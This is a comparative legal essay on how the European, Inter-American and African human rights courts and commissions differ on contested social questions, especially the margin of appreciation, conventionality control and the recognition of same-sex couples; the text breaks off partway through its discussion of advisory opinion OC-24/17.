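# How the European, Inter-American and African Human Rights Systems Disagree on Contested Social Questions

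## The three regional systems and what counts as a disagreement between them

Europe, the Americas and Africa each have a regional human rights treaty and a court that interprets it. All three treaties protect life, liberty, fair trial, religion and free expression, but the systems do not always reach the same results. For example, the Inter-American Court reads the American Convention as giving same-sex couples a right to marry. The European Court reads the European Convention as giving them a right to some form of legal recognition, which may fall short of marriage. Neither the African Court nor the African Commission has ruled on a claim by a same-sex couple whose state refused to marry them.

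Human rights treaties use broad words such as "private life", "dignity" and "degrading", and many lawyers and governments expect courts to supply the detail. Some AI developers hope for the same, since case law seems to offer ready definitions for a system told to respect human rights. How much the courts can supply depends on how often they really disagree. Comparing outcomes alone is a poor way to judge this, because the couple's three answers come from bodies that have different powers, hear from different people and bind different sets of states.

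### Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950. It binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is larger than the European Union and separate from it. The Council had 47 members until it expelled Russia in 2022. The European Court sits in Strasbourg and has one judge for each state.

Access to the Court is simpler than in the other two regions. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation claiming to be the victim of a violation may apply directly under Article 34 of the Convention. Applicants must first use up the remedies in their own country and then apply within four months of the final national decision. States may also sue one another. A commission screened applications until a 1998 reform abolished it and made the Court's jurisdiction compulsory, so a state that belongs to the Convention cannot prevent its residents from applying to the Court.

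Many people use this access. About 53,450 cases were pending in early 2026, even after an 11% fall in a year, according to ECHR Blog's *The Court's Annual Report and Opening of the Judicial Year* (2026). A contested social question that arises anywhere in Europe is therefore likely to reach the Strasbourg court eventually.

### The Americas

The American Convention on Human Rights took effect in 1978. The Inter-American Commission in Washington and the seven-judge Inter-American Court in San José apply it. Both belong to the system of the Organization of American States (OAS).

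These bodies have more authority over some states than others. Every OAS member answers to the Commission, which applies the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man (1948) to members that never ratified the Convention, including the United States and Canada. Jamaica, Grenada and Dominica ratified the Convention but have not accepted the Court's contentious jurisdiction (its power to decide disputes). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 35 OAS members and lists 20 states that have accepted that jurisdiction: Argentina, Barbados, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay.

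Venezuela may be a twenty-first. It denounced the Convention in 2012, with effect from September 2013. In July 2019 Juan Guaidó, whom the National Assembly had appointed interim president, deposited a new ratification that purported to undo the exit retroactively. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Press Release 61/2025* (2025), the judges held in August 2025 that the deposit was valid and that the Convention had been in force for Venezuela without a break since 1977. The case concerned twelve municipal police officers detained between 2016 and 2018. The Venezuelan state had argued the opposite, so the count depends on whether one accepts the Court's view or the state's.

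Trinidad and Tobago's departure is less doubtful. It denounced the Convention in May 1998 and left a year later. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights noted that a state that leaves is still responsible for what it did before its exit took effect. There has also been talk of leaving in Peru. In August, Panamericana Televisión's *Ministro Ernesto Álvarez* (2026) reported that Álvarez, the justice minister, denied that the cabinet had discussed it.

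Only the Inter-American Commission or a state can send a case to the Inter-American Court. Anyone may petition the Commission, which investigates and, if it finds a violation, writes a report with recommendations. The case may then go to the Court, where the alleged victims become parties in their own right. They have two months to file a brief with their own evidence and claims for reparation, but they must keep to the facts as the Commission framed them. The state then has two months to answer. Outsiders may also submit written opinions. The Court delivered 37 judgments in 2024, a small number for a region of more than 600 million people, and the Commission's choices strongly influence which questions reach the judges.

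### Africa

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, binds every member of the African Union except Morocco. The Charter had no court for its first two decades in force. It created the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which opened in November 1987 and has its secretariat in Banjul. Individuals and organisations may complain to the Commission about any state party, even if they are not the victims.

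The African Court in Arusha is newer than the other two courts and has a more limited reach. According to its activity report for 2025, its founding protocol dates from June 1998 and took effect in January 2004. The Court began work in 2006 with eleven judges. It may apply any human rights treaty that the state concerned has ratified, including the Maputo Protocol, the 2003 African treaty on women's rights. In principle, this gives it a wider body of law to apply than either of the other courts has.

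Access to the African Court is limited. A state that ratifies the Court's protocol can face cases from the African Commission, African intergovernmental organisations and, in some circumstances, other states. Individuals and non-governmental organisations can sue a state only if it has also made a separate declaration under Article 34(6), and non-governmental organisations need observer status with the Commission as well. Amnesty International's *As it turns 20, the African Court needs more support* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the protocol, twelve had at some time made the declaration, and seven still allowed direct access after five withdrawals. According to the Court's register, the seven are Malawi and, in West Africa, Burkina Faso, Mali, Ghana, The Gambia, Niger and Guinea-Bissau.

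The other routes to the Court have hardly compensated. In twenty years the African Commission has referred three cases to it, by Amnesty International's count. One concerned the Ogiek, an indigenous community in Kenya, who could not have sued there themselves because Kenya has never made the declaration. Very few cases have come from Central, North or Southern Africa. In July 2026 the Court's registrar, Robert Eno, urged governments to make or renew the declaration. Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, doubts that such appeals can work, because the system depends on governments volunteering for scrutiny they have strong reasons to avoid.

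The Court's decisions reflect who could bring cases to it. It has finalised just over 250 cases, and in almost 150 of them it determined whether a state had violated rights. Many of those judgments concern fair trial, the treatment of detainees and elections. Litigants have seldom asked the Court to decide divisive questions about family, sex and religion.

### Two courts outside the three systems

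Commentators sometimes count two further courts as part of the regional systems. Both are separate, and both matter here.

The Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), in Abuja, belongs to a regional economic bloc and is not an organ of the African Union. Since 2005 it has heard human rights complaints directly from individuals, who need not try their national courts first, and it regularly applies the African Charter. Its judgments bind the states they concern. The court can therefore interpret the Charter on points that the African Court and the African Commission have never addressed, but its interpretation does not represent the position of either body and applies only to ECOWAS members. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the bloc in January 2025. The ECOWAS Court's own rulings are not always consistent either. Bello (2026), in *The Temporal Jurisdiction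 of the ECOWAS Court of Justice*, asks whether its rulings on how far back its jurisdiction extends contradict one another or mark a change of position, and argues for new rules on how the court reviews its decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets the law of the EU's 27 members. That law includes a Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds member states only when they implement EU law. Most human rights questions reach the court when a national judge asks how to interpret an EU rule. All 27 states are parties to the European Convention, but the EU itself is not, so nobody can appeal from the Luxembourg court to the European Court of Human Rights. The two courts try to interpret rights consistently. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, the Charter gives it the same meaning but allows EU law to protect it further. When the Luxembourg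 court requires a state to recognise a marriage from elsewhere in the EU, it relies on the freedom to move between member states, and the ruling does not change what the Convention requires of non-EU countries such as Norway or Türkiye.

### What a judgment, a recommendation and an advisory opinion oblige a state to do

In all three systems, a judgment formally binds only the state that was party to the case (Article 46 of the European Convention, Article 68 of the American Convention and Article 30 of the African Court's protocol). A European Court ruling against Russia on same-sex couples, for example, does not bind Italy. But it shows Italy how the Court will probably decide the next case, and most governments and national judges treat that as a strong reason to adjust. The European and Inter-American Courts take different views on how strong that reason is.

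The systems also differ in who checks that a state complies. In Europe, a committee of government representatives does this. The Inter-American Court supervises its own judgments, holds hearings on them and can report a defaulting state to the OAS General Assembly. In Africa, the political bodies of the African Union are responsible, and Amnesty International criticises them as not proactive enough.

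Both commissions issue recommendations. These have legal weight because a state that ratified the treaty accepted the commission's role in good faith, and the Inter-American Court held in 1997 that states must make every effort to comply. But they lack the force of a judgment. Of 156 merits reports that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has published, states have fully complied with 8.3% and partly with 62.8%. The Commission is monitoring cases against 17 states. For six of them (the Bahamas, Belize, Cuba, Grenada, Jamaica and the United States), a recommendation is the most the system can produce, because the Court cannot hear cases against them.

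An advisory opinion answers a legal question outside any dispute, so there is no losing party to bind. Who may ask varies a good deal:

- In the Americas, any OAS member state may put a question about the Convention or about other human rights treaties that apply in the region, and may ask whether its own laws are compatible with them. OAS bodies may ask too. In one such opinion, from 2020, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt with what a state still owes after it denounces the Convention.
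- In Europe, the highest courts of states that have ratified Protocol 16 may ask about a case before them. The protocol states outright that the answer does not bind.
- In Africa, the African Union, its organs, its member states and African organisations that the Union recognises may ask. The African Court read that last category strictly in 2017 and turned away a Nigerian non-governmental organisation, which closed off one way around the limits on direct access.

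The Inter-American Court acknowledged in its first advisory opinion, in 1982, that these opinions lack the binding force of its judgments. It has since come to expect national authorities to follow them anyway, but some national courts disagree. This matters for the couple at the start because the Inter-American answer on marriage, though more generous than the European one, rests on a weaker legal instrument. It comes from OC-24/17, an advisory opinion that Costa Rica requested, while the European duty of recognition comes from judgments in disputes.

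### Four kinds of difference

Two systems can reach different results on the same question in four ways.

1. The treaties have different words. The American Convention protects life "in general, from the moment of conception"; the European Convention has no mention of conception.
2. The courts read the same words differently. Both conventions give "men and women of marriageable age" a right to marry, and only the Inter-American Court concludes that states must open marriage to same-sex couples.
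3. The courts apply the same standard to different facts. Asking in each case whether the penalty for defamation was proportionate, the African Court ruled in 2014 against Burkina Faso for jailing a journalist for a year, and the European Court in 2007 let stand modest fines on a French novelist and his publisher.
4. One system has a ruling and another has silence. The Inter-American Court has set out how states should let people change their registered sex, and neither African body has decided a case on it.

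Two courts disagree in the strict sense only when they read the same words differently. Where the treaties' wording differs, the states agreed to different things and both courts may be right. This distinction is not always clear, because a court can read a distinctive phrase so narrowly that it makes little difference, or use a small variation in wording to justify a result it would have reached anyway. When rulings differ because the facts differ, the apparent disagreement tends to disappear on closer examination. The European Court had held in 2004 that prison for defamation is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, so it would very likely have sided with the journalist from Burkina Faso.

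Silence is the easiest of the four to misread. The African Court has taken no position on the claims of same-sex couples, and in most of the continent a couple could not bring the question to it. Many African states criminalise homosexuality, but their laws reflect the positions of governments and are not evidence that the Court has rejected those claims. Narrow rulings can be misread too. When the European Court finds no violation, it has often decided only that the Convention leaves the choice to the state, so a state that goes further breaks no rule.

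Even a true disagreement seldom puts a government in an impossible position, because the courts set minimums and a government can meet the higher one. A country that opened marriage to same-sex couples, for example, would satisfy both the San José and the Strasbourg courts. Their rulings would conflict only if one court forbade what the other required. That can happen only where protecting one person's right means limiting another's, as with hate speech or insult to religion.

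## Deference to states and conventionality control

A court that sets minimum standards must also decide how much say governments have in setting them. The European Court often defers to governments. When European countries disagree about a question, it may accept a national answer that its own judges would not have chosen. It calls this latitude the margin of appreciation. The Inter-American Court expects national authorities to apply the American Convention as the Court has interpreted it, even if their country was not a party to the case. It calls this duty conventionality control.

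The margin of appreciation concerns how strictly an international court reviews a state's decision, while conventionality control concerns what national judges and officials do with an international court's interpretation. A court could use both doctrines, but in practice each court relies heavily on one, and that choice affects who wins.

### How the European Court defers

The commission that used to screen European applications had used the idea of a margin to review emergency measures since the 1950s, but the classic statement of it is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside case* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, had brought out an English edition of a Danish handbook for children that included a section on sex. English courts convicted him in 1971 under the obscenity laws and had the seized copies destroyed. The European Court found no violation of his freedom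 of expression. It saw no uniform European conception of morals, and thought that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were better placed to decide what morals required. But it kept the final say, describing the margin as going hand in hand with European supervision.

Later cases turned this into a fairly regular sequence:

1. The Court identifies the right and the interference with it. It checks that the restriction had a basis in law and an aim the Convention permits, such as protecting health, morals or the rights of others.
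2. It looks for a European consensus by comparing the laws of the member states. A clear majority can be enough, and the Court sometimes gives weight to a trend.
3. It sets the width of the margin. Consensus narrows it. Disagreement widens it, especially on sensitive moral questions. The margin also tends to be narrower when an important part of someone's identity is at stake.
4. It asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the individual's interest and the public's. With a narrow margin the state needs weighty reasons, and with a wide one the Court accepts any reasonable solution.

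Judgments do not always follow this order, and the second step gives the judges considerable discretion. A majority of states may give same-sex couples some legal status while only a few let them marry, so whether there is a consensus depends on what the Court decides to count. Consensus also matters more now than it did in 1976, when the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain was not in breach even though most Council of Europe states had let Handyside's book circulate. Today a majority like that would normally count against the government. Fenwick and Fenwick (2024) explain in *Relying on Human Rights Treaties to establish access to Same-sex registered Partnerships* that a lack of consensus widens the margin and so makes a finding of violation less likely.

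The Court also considers how a state reached its decision, an approach known as process-based review. In two 2012 cases about press freedom and privacy, it held that it would need strong reasons to override national courts that had properly weighed the rights at stake. In 2013, in a case about a British ban on political advertising, it gave particular importance to the quality of the debate in parliament and of the review by the courts. The Court may still make its own assessment when national reasoning has been careful. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Report on the First Effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025) gives the example of Germany's ban on strikes by civil servants. Germany's constitutional court had examined the ban at length, but the European Court assessed it independently before finding it proportionate.

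### What Protocol 15 changed

For decades the margin of appreciation existed only in case law. Protocol 15, which took effect on 1 August 2021, added it to the preamble of the European Convention. The new paragraph gives states the primary responsibility for securing Convention rights and recognises their margin, "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court.

Governments originally considered putting these principles in the body of the treaty, according to Human Rights House Foundation's *New convention protocol open to signature*. Non-governmental organisations opposed even the reference in the preamble and warned against any lowering of protection. Malenovský's *Decoding the Text, Causes for, and Consequences of Protocol No. 15* (2016) interprets the change as an attempt to weaken the Convention's quasi-federal features and return some control to governments. The Council of Europe's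 *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 15* (2013) describes the paragraph more modestly, as consistent with the doctrine the Court had already developed.

The figures show little sign of a sudden change. The Council of Europe examined 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024 and found that about 3,776 mentioned subsidiarity (the principle that states protect rights first and the Court steps in afterwards) or the margin. These references peaked in 2014 and 2015 and were already falling when the protocol took effect. Only about 23 judgments had cited the new paragraph. But counting words is a poor measure of deference, since judges may apply a familiar doctrine without naming it. Governments may also have influenced the Court earlier, when they negotiated the reform in 2012, which would fit the peak in 2014 and 2015.

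### How conventionality control developed

Conventionality control began with a case about an amnesty. Chilean police shot Luis Almonacid Arellano, a teacher, in September 1973, days after the military coup. In 1978 the military government decreed an amnesty for most crimes committed since it took power, and in 1997 a military court used it to close the case. In *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the killing was a crime against humanity, that no amnesty could cover it and that the decree had no legal effect.

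Article 2 of the American Convention obliges states to bring their laws into line with the treaty. Chilean courts had declined to apply the amnesty in several cases since 1998, but the Court found this insufficient because judges could change their minds while the decree remained in force. The legislature had to remove the decree, and if it failed to do so, national courts had to refuse to apply it. The Court called this "a sort of 'conventionality control'" and told national judges to consider both the treaty and the Court's interpretation of it.

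*Almonacid* applied the duty of conventionality control to judges. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later clarified that courts at every level must carry it out, within the limits of their powers and procedures, even when no party asks them to. In *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011), it extended the duty to every public authority.

*Extractos de la resolución de la Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos* (González Espinosa, 2013) sets out the facts of that case. In 1976 Uruguayan and Argentine soldiers seized María Claudia García, who was 19 and about seven months pregnant, in Buenos Aires. The Uruguayan authorities took her to Montevideo and, after she gave birth there, gave the baby to a policeman and his wife. García disappeared. A 1986 law protected those responsible, and Uruguayan voters declined to overturn it in 1989 and 2009. The Inter-American Court held that the law had no effect.

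Uruguay's parliament responded in 2011 with a law to reopen prosecutions, but in February 2013 its Supreme Court struck down two of the law's main provisions. The judges accepted that the Inter-American Court had final authority on the Convention but insisted on their own authority over Uruguay's constitution. They found nothing in national law that required them to treat Inter-American judgments as binding precedent.

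The Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered within a month, in a compliance order of 20 March 2013. It distinguished two situations:

- **The state was a party to the case.** All its authorities must carry out the judgment in full, and no national court may use its own reading of the Convention to avoid doing so.
- **The state was not a party.** Its authorities must still test national law against the Convention, taking into account the Court's precedents "según corresponda" (as appropriate).

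An authority's duty when a law conflicts with the Convention depends on its powers. Legislators have to repeal or amend the law. Judges have to interpret it compatibly with the Convention where the wording allows, or leave it unapplied. Judges who have no power to set a statute aside must use whatever procedure national law provides, such as a referral to a constitutional court. The Inter-American Court accepted in *Liakat Ali Alibux v. Suriname* (2014) that the Convention does not prescribe one model of judicial review. Officials have the same duty to follow the Convention in their own decisions.

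It is less clear how firmly this binds states that were not parties to the case. Hitters, in *Un avance en el control de convencionalidad*, takes the 2013 order to mean that the Court's interpretation binds every state that has joined the Convention. The words "taking into account" and "as appropriate" suggest a weaker duty, perhaps to follow precedent unless there is a good reason not to. It is also disputed whether any such duty extends to advisory opinions like OC-24/17.

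The European and Inter-American Courts both describe their role as subsidiary, but the European Court takes this to mean that states have some choice in how to resolve an issue, while the Inter-American Court takes it to mean that states have the first opportunity to apply the Court's own answer. The difference narrows where European case law is settled, because the European Court then also expects national judges to follow it, although it does not tell judges across Europe to set statutes aside.

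### Why disagreement in the region does not limit the Inter-American Court

The Inter-American Court uses agreement among its member states' laws to support an interpretation, but does not treat disagreement as a reason to defer to states. In OC-24/17, it stated that a lack of consensus in some countries could not justify denying rights to sexual minorities or prolonging the discrimination they had suffered.

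The Inter-American Court's reasoning is that human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. If most states treat a group badly, their laws are evidence of the problem and cannot define what the group is owed. The Court therefore asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate, and the test is no easier to pass when many states have similar laws. The region's history probably matters too. When the Court began work in 1979, military governments ruled much of Latin America, and their common practice would have been a poor guide to human rights.

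Abrusci (2019), in *The European Court of Human Rights and Its Contribution to Judicial Fragmentation*, found that the regional bodies rarely reach contradictory results on similar cases. When they do, the European Court is always one of the bodies in conflict, which she attributes partly to its use of the margin of appreciation. Some of the pattern may arise because the European Court decides far more cases than the others and is often the first to face a new question.

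### The African bodies

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has accepted a limited margin of appreciation. *Garreth Anver Prince v. South Africa* (2004) concerned a South African Rastafarian who had finished his legal studies but had two convictions for possessing cannabis and intended to keep using it for religious reasons. The Law Society refused to register the community service he needed to become an attorney. The Commission found no violation and agreed that a state is usually better placed to choose policies suited to its own society. It rejected South Africa's argument for much broader deference, which would have left the Commission with little to supervise. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has since endorsed the Commission's position on the margin.

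The African Court has nonetheless ordered major changes to national law. Christopher Mtikila, a Tanzanian clergyman and opposition politician, wanted to stand for election without joining a party, which the constitution prohibited. The government defended the ban as suited to the country's history and needs. In *Mtikila v. Tanzania* (2013), the Court held that the ban violated the rights to take part in government, to associate freely and to equal treatment. It ordered Tanzania to end the violation within a reasonable time through constitutional and legislative measures.

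The African bodies fall between the other two systems. They recognise a margin of appreciation, but do not search systematically for consensus among states as the European Court does. The African Court orders states to change their laws, as the Inter-American Court does, but it has not established a general duty on judges in other states to disregard similar laws.

*Mtikila* also gives a reason not to rank the courts by strictness. In *Castañeda Gutman v. Mexico* (2008), the Inter-American Court had allowed Mexico to let only political parties nominate candidates. The African judges distinguished that case because a Mexican party could nominate someone who was not a member, whereas Tanzania required candidates to be members as well.

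### One restriction, two results

The choice of model can affect how a court decides a case. Suppose a country allows only burial, so a widow cannot have her husband cremated, as he asked in writing. Parliament passed the law after long hearings, citing respect for the dead, and the constitutional court upheld it. Half the countries in the region have similar laws. The widow relies on her right to private life, which the European and American Conventions both protect.

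The European Court would probably treat this as a sensitive moral question on which states disagree, and allow the state a wide margin of appreciation. The widow would probably lose, because parliament and the national judges had considered the interests of people like her.

The Inter-American Court would not count the disagreement against her. It would ask whether a total ban was necessary to ensure respect for the dead, and regulated crematoria would seem an obvious alternative. She would probably win. The state would have to change its law, and judges in other countries would have to reconsider similar bans.

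If 40 of the 46 European states allowed cremation, the margin of appreciation would narrow, and the widow might well win in Strasbourg too. The European result depends on what other countries do, even when her right and the burden on her stay the same.

### The case for deference

The argument for deference starts from the wording of the European Convention, which allows many restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". Those words do not settle whether a country may ban cremation, for example, so someone has to make a judgement on which reasonable people differ. A national parliament knows local conditions, and voters can replace its members but not the judges in Strasbourg. On this argument, the Court should intervene only when the national choice is unreasonable or when European states broadly agree on a different answer.

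There is also a practical argument for deference, since the Court depends on governments to carry out its judgments. Fenwick and Fenwick think the Court relies on consensus largely because it does not want to alienate states with strong cultural or religious positions.

The premise about parliaments is weakest when the applicant belongs to an unpopular minority. Local knowledge may then just mean knowing that most voters dislike the group, and the right to vote is little help to people who will always be outvoted. Fenwick and Fenwick argue that consensus analysis lets this prejudice into the Court's decisions, because it counts discriminatory laws as evidence that Europe has not agreed. Deference can also lead to thin reasoning. Willems (2024), in *Same-sex marriage as a human right*, criticises the Court for accepting Austria's marriage law because marriage has "deep-rooted social and cultural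 connotations", without explaining what these were.

Critics also object to double standards, because two people with the same complaint can get different results if one lives in a country whose parliament held a better debate. Defenders reply that the Convention promises a minimum and was never meant to make national laws uniform. This reply is fairly convincing for a rule like the burial law, which affects everyone in the country in much the same way, but much less so for a rule that burdens only people who lack the votes to change it.

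### The case for conventionality control

Supporters of conventionality control argue that states agreed to change conflicting laws when they ratified the American Convention, and that under general treaty law a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. National judges are part of the state, so the treaty binds them too. The Convention also created a court to interpret it. Once that court has found that a type of law violates the Convention, it seems wasteful to make each new victim litigate for years to get the same ruling, and unfair for the same right to mean less in Paraguay than in Peru.

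Accepting the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction does not clearly oblige a state to follow the Court's precedents, and this is the weak point in the case for conventionality control. Article 68 of the American Convention binds states only to judgments in their own cases, so critics regard conventionality control as a power that the Court gave itself.

The best reply is that some national courts had already accepted the Inter-American Court's interpretations as authoritative. In 1995, eleven years before *Almonacid*, Costa Rica's constitutional chamber held that these interpretations had, in principle, the same value as the provisions they interpreted. Peru's constitutional tribunal relied on Peru's own constitution to treat the Court's reasoning as binding on national authorities. In countries like these, national law supplies the consent that the treaty's text may lack, but this reply does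 not apply where national courts have refused to accept the Court's interpretations as authoritative.

Such refusals also weaken the promise of uniform protection. IGSD's *Conventionality Control Memorandum* (2026) describes national approaches as often inconsistent and dependent on context. Even one country's position can change, as Argentina's did. Its Supreme Court said in 2004 that its decisions should in principle follow those of the Inter-American Court, but in 2017 it refused to revoke one of its own judgments when the Inter-American Court required it to. A person's protection then depends on the views of national judges, and critics of the European model complain about the same kind of variation.

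The democratic objection is harder to answer. Uruguayans had voted twice on their amnesty law and kept it. The Inter-American Court replied that human rights limit majority rule, particularly where violations are grave. This is persuasive when a law shields people responsible for crimes such as enforced disappearance, as in *Almonacid* and *Gelman*, because international law on such crimes is unusually settled. On contested social questions, governments often dispute whether the right exists, so requiring them to follow the Court's view is a considerably greater demand.

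## Same-sex couples: partnership and marriage

Governments that refuse to marry same-sex couples usually argue that no treaty they signed gives those couples a right to marry. The European Court largely accepts that argument, and the Inter-American Court rejects it. The two courts interpret clauses with similar but not identical wording.

| | European Convention | American Convention |
|---|---|---|
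| Marriage | Article 12: "men and women of marriageable age" may marry and found a family, according to national law | Article 17(2): "men and women of marriageable age" may marry and raise a family if they meet the conditions in national law, and those conditions must respect non-discrimination |
| Family | Article 8: respect for private and family life | Article 17(1): society and the state must protect the family; Article 11(2): no arbitrary interference with private life or family |
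| Equality | Article 14: no discrimination in enjoying Convention rights, on an open list of grounds (Protocol 12 goes further, but only some states have ratified it) | Article 1(1): a similar rule, with a list ending in "any other social condition"; Article 24: equal protection in all national law |

The American Convention's wording is slightly more helpful to same-sex couples than the European Convention's. Its marriage clause bars states from setting discriminatory conditions for marriage, and its guarantee of equal protection in Article 24 applies to every national law, including laws on matters outside the Convention. Neither treaty mentions same-sex couples or specifies that a marriage must be between a man and a woman.

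### How the European Court came to require recognition

Horst Schalk and Johann Kopf asked to marry in Vienna in 2002, and the authorities refused. In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), the European Court accepted that the phrase "men and women" in Article 12, read alone, could cover two men or two women. But the other articles grant rights to "everyone" or provide that "no one" may suffer certain treatment, so the judges took the wording of Article 12 to be deliberate. They also noted that marriage in the 1950s meant a union between a man and a woman. They no longer considered the right to marry limited to different-sex couples in all circumstances, but they left each state to decide whether to allow same-sex marriage.

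The Court did hold that a same-sex couple in a stable relationship has a "family life" under Article 8, just as a different-sex couple does. The applicants still lost, because Austria had introduced registered partnerships in January 2010, while the case was pending. Most European states gave same-sex couples no legal status at that time, so the Court allowed Austria to choose when to act.

In *Oliari v. Italy* (2015), the European Court held that Italy had violated Article 8 by not introducing any form of legal recognition for same-sex couples, and that it had to provide a "specific legal framework" for them. The Court relied partly on the fact that a thin majority of states, 24 of 47, had by then legislated for some form of recognition. It also relied on facts particular to Italy, where the constitutional court had called for legislation and most of the public supported it. Three of the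 judges wanted to confine the reasoning to those facts, which gave governments elsewhere room to argue that the duty did not apply to them.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023) removed most of the discretion states had over recognising same-sex couples. Three couples had given notice of marriage in Moscow in 2009 and St Petersburg in 2013. The registry offices turned them away because Russian law defines marriage as a union between a man and a woman, and Russia offered no other status. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, found a violation by 14 votes to 3. It held that every member state must give same-sex couples a legal framework with "adequate recognition and protection". The Court considered the margin of appreciation narrow because thirty states by then recognised such couples, 18 of them through marriage, and because the claim concerned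 an important part of the applicants' identity. It could still decide the case after Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe because it kept jurisdiction over events before 16 September 2022.

Critics accused the Court of inventing a right. Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek argued in dissent that states had agreed to protect rights whose content was settled, and that a change of this size belonged to elected parliaments or a new protocol. Verfassungsblog's *No New Rights in Fedotova* replies that *Oliari* had already laid down a general duty, since the three judges who wanted to limit it to Italy had to write a separate opinion. A new protocol would also need the agreement of governments that actively exclude same-sex couples, as Poppelwell-Scevak (2023) points out in *‘Until social norms say I do’*.

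### What a legal framework must contain

The Court has named maintenance, taxation, inheritance and the partners' duties to help each other as matters that the law should regulate, but it has not set out a full list of rights. It also treats official recognition as valuable regardless of the legal benefits that come with it.

This rules out Russia's main practical argument, that partners could already make wills and take out mortgages like anyone else. Those private arrangements gave them no status as a couple that they could invoke before courts and officials. The European Court of Human Rights added that having to go to court to secure basic needs itself hindered private and family life.

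Beyond that, states may choose the form of recognition and much of its content. A register that gave couples a certificate but no right to maintenance or inheritance would probably fail. How far a partnership may fall short of marriage is less clear. Poppelwell-Scevak criticises the Court for leaving couples and governments to guess what "adequate" means. Judge Darian Pavli, who voted with the majority on Article 8, called the requirement a "rather barebones instruction". He thought the Court's discrimination case law would supply some limits, because a government must justify each benefit it withholds from same-sex couples in comparable situations. The Court had already ruled, for example, that a state that let unmarried different-sex partners take over a deceased partner's tenancy had to let same-sex partners do the same.

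The duty has not guaranteed recognition in practice. ILGA-Europe's *We welcome the EU’s Top Court landmark judgment* refers to two later European Court judgments against Poland, one for having no legal framework for same-sex couples and one concerning couples who had married abroad. The EU's Court of Justice cited both in November 2025 when it required Poland to recognise same-sex marriages from other EU states. PinkNews' *Poland’s top court overturns plan to recognise EU same-sex marriages* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the plan to register these marriages.

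### Why Russian public opinion did not justify refusal

Russia cited surveys from 2021 in which 69% of respondents were intolerant of homosexual people and opposed any recognition of same-sex couples. The government argued that if Italian support for recognition had counted in *Oliari*, Russian opposition should count too.

The Court replied that public opinion in Italy had not been decisive. It held that a minority's rights would mean little if they depended on the majority's acceptance, and that democracy requires fair treatment of minorities as well as majority rule. It also rejected Russia's argument that it was protecting the traditional family. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim in principle, but did not see how recognising same-sex couples would stop anyone else from marrying or having children.

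This reasoning is in tension with the Court's use of European consensus. The Court gave no weight to the views of most Russians but gave weight to the laws of most European states, which usually reflect what their voters will accept. One defence is that widespread legislation shows that recognition is workable and compatible with democratic life, while a survey shows only that people dislike it. That justifies using consensus to expand protection, but it is a weaker reason for withholding protection where consensus is missing, as the Court does with marriage.

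### Why Europe does not require marriage

The Grand Chamber did not examine a claim to marriage in *Fedotova*, because the Court had already rejected the applicants' complaint under Article 12. It restated its earlier position that Articles 8, 12 and 14 do not oblige states to open marriage to same-sex couples. The Court reasons that Article 12, which deals specifically with marriage, leaves the matter to national law, and that the more general Articles 8 and 14 should not be read to impose a duty that Article 12 does not.

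Poppelwell-Scevak objects that the Court counted states offering only marriage towards a consensus on recognition, yet left marriage out of the resulting duty. The objection has some force, but a state that lets same-sex couples marry plainly recognises them. Only 18 states did so, well short of a majority, and that number matters more for the question of marriage. Andorra, Estonia, Greece and Liechtenstein have since opened marriage to same-sex couples, and the Court described its interpretation as the position "to date", so it could change that interpretation.

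### A child with two mothers

In July the Court decided a case about a child whose parents' home country did not recognise them as a couple. A.P. and her partner E.K., two Polish women living in Britain, had a son, R.P., in London in 2014. His British birth certificate names both women as his parents. Poland refused to register it because Polish law does not allow a child to have two parents of the same sex. Without a Polish certificate, R.P. could not get a Polish passport, although he was a Polish citizen.

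In *A.P. and R.P. v. Poland* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated the boy's right to private life and discriminated against him, but it rejected most of the other complaints. Tryfonidou (2026) explains why in *Cross-Border Recognition of Parenthood by Same-Sex Couples under the ECHR*. The refusal left the child's identity and civil status uncertain, and the Polish authorities had paid too little attention to his interests. But the family lived together in Britain without difficulty and had no concrete plans to move to Poland, so the Court found no violation of their right to family life.

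It is unclear what the Court would decide if a family did want to move. Tryfonidou warns that refusal may discourage families from moving, in which case their residence abroad is poor evidence that they have suffered no harm. The Court also gave weight to the lack of any other way to establish the relationship in Poland, which leaves open whether a state could refuse registration if it offered an alternative such as adoption. The effect on the child must also be fairly serious. ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 4 26* (2026) reports that in a companion case with a British birth mother and a Polish partner, the Court declared the application inadmissible because the harm did not appear serious enough.

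### The argument for marriage in OC-24/17

Costa Rica did not ask the Inter-American Court about marriage. It asked in 2016 whether states had to recognise the property rights arising from a same-sex relationship, and whether they needed a legal institution to do so. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion OC-24/17* (2017) goes considerably further. Its argument, which it does not set out in this form, runs roughly as follows:

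1. The American Convention forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation. The Court established this in *Atala Riffo v. Chile* (2012), the case of a Chilean judge who lost custody of her daughters after she began living with a woman. It read sexual orientation into the words "any other social condition".
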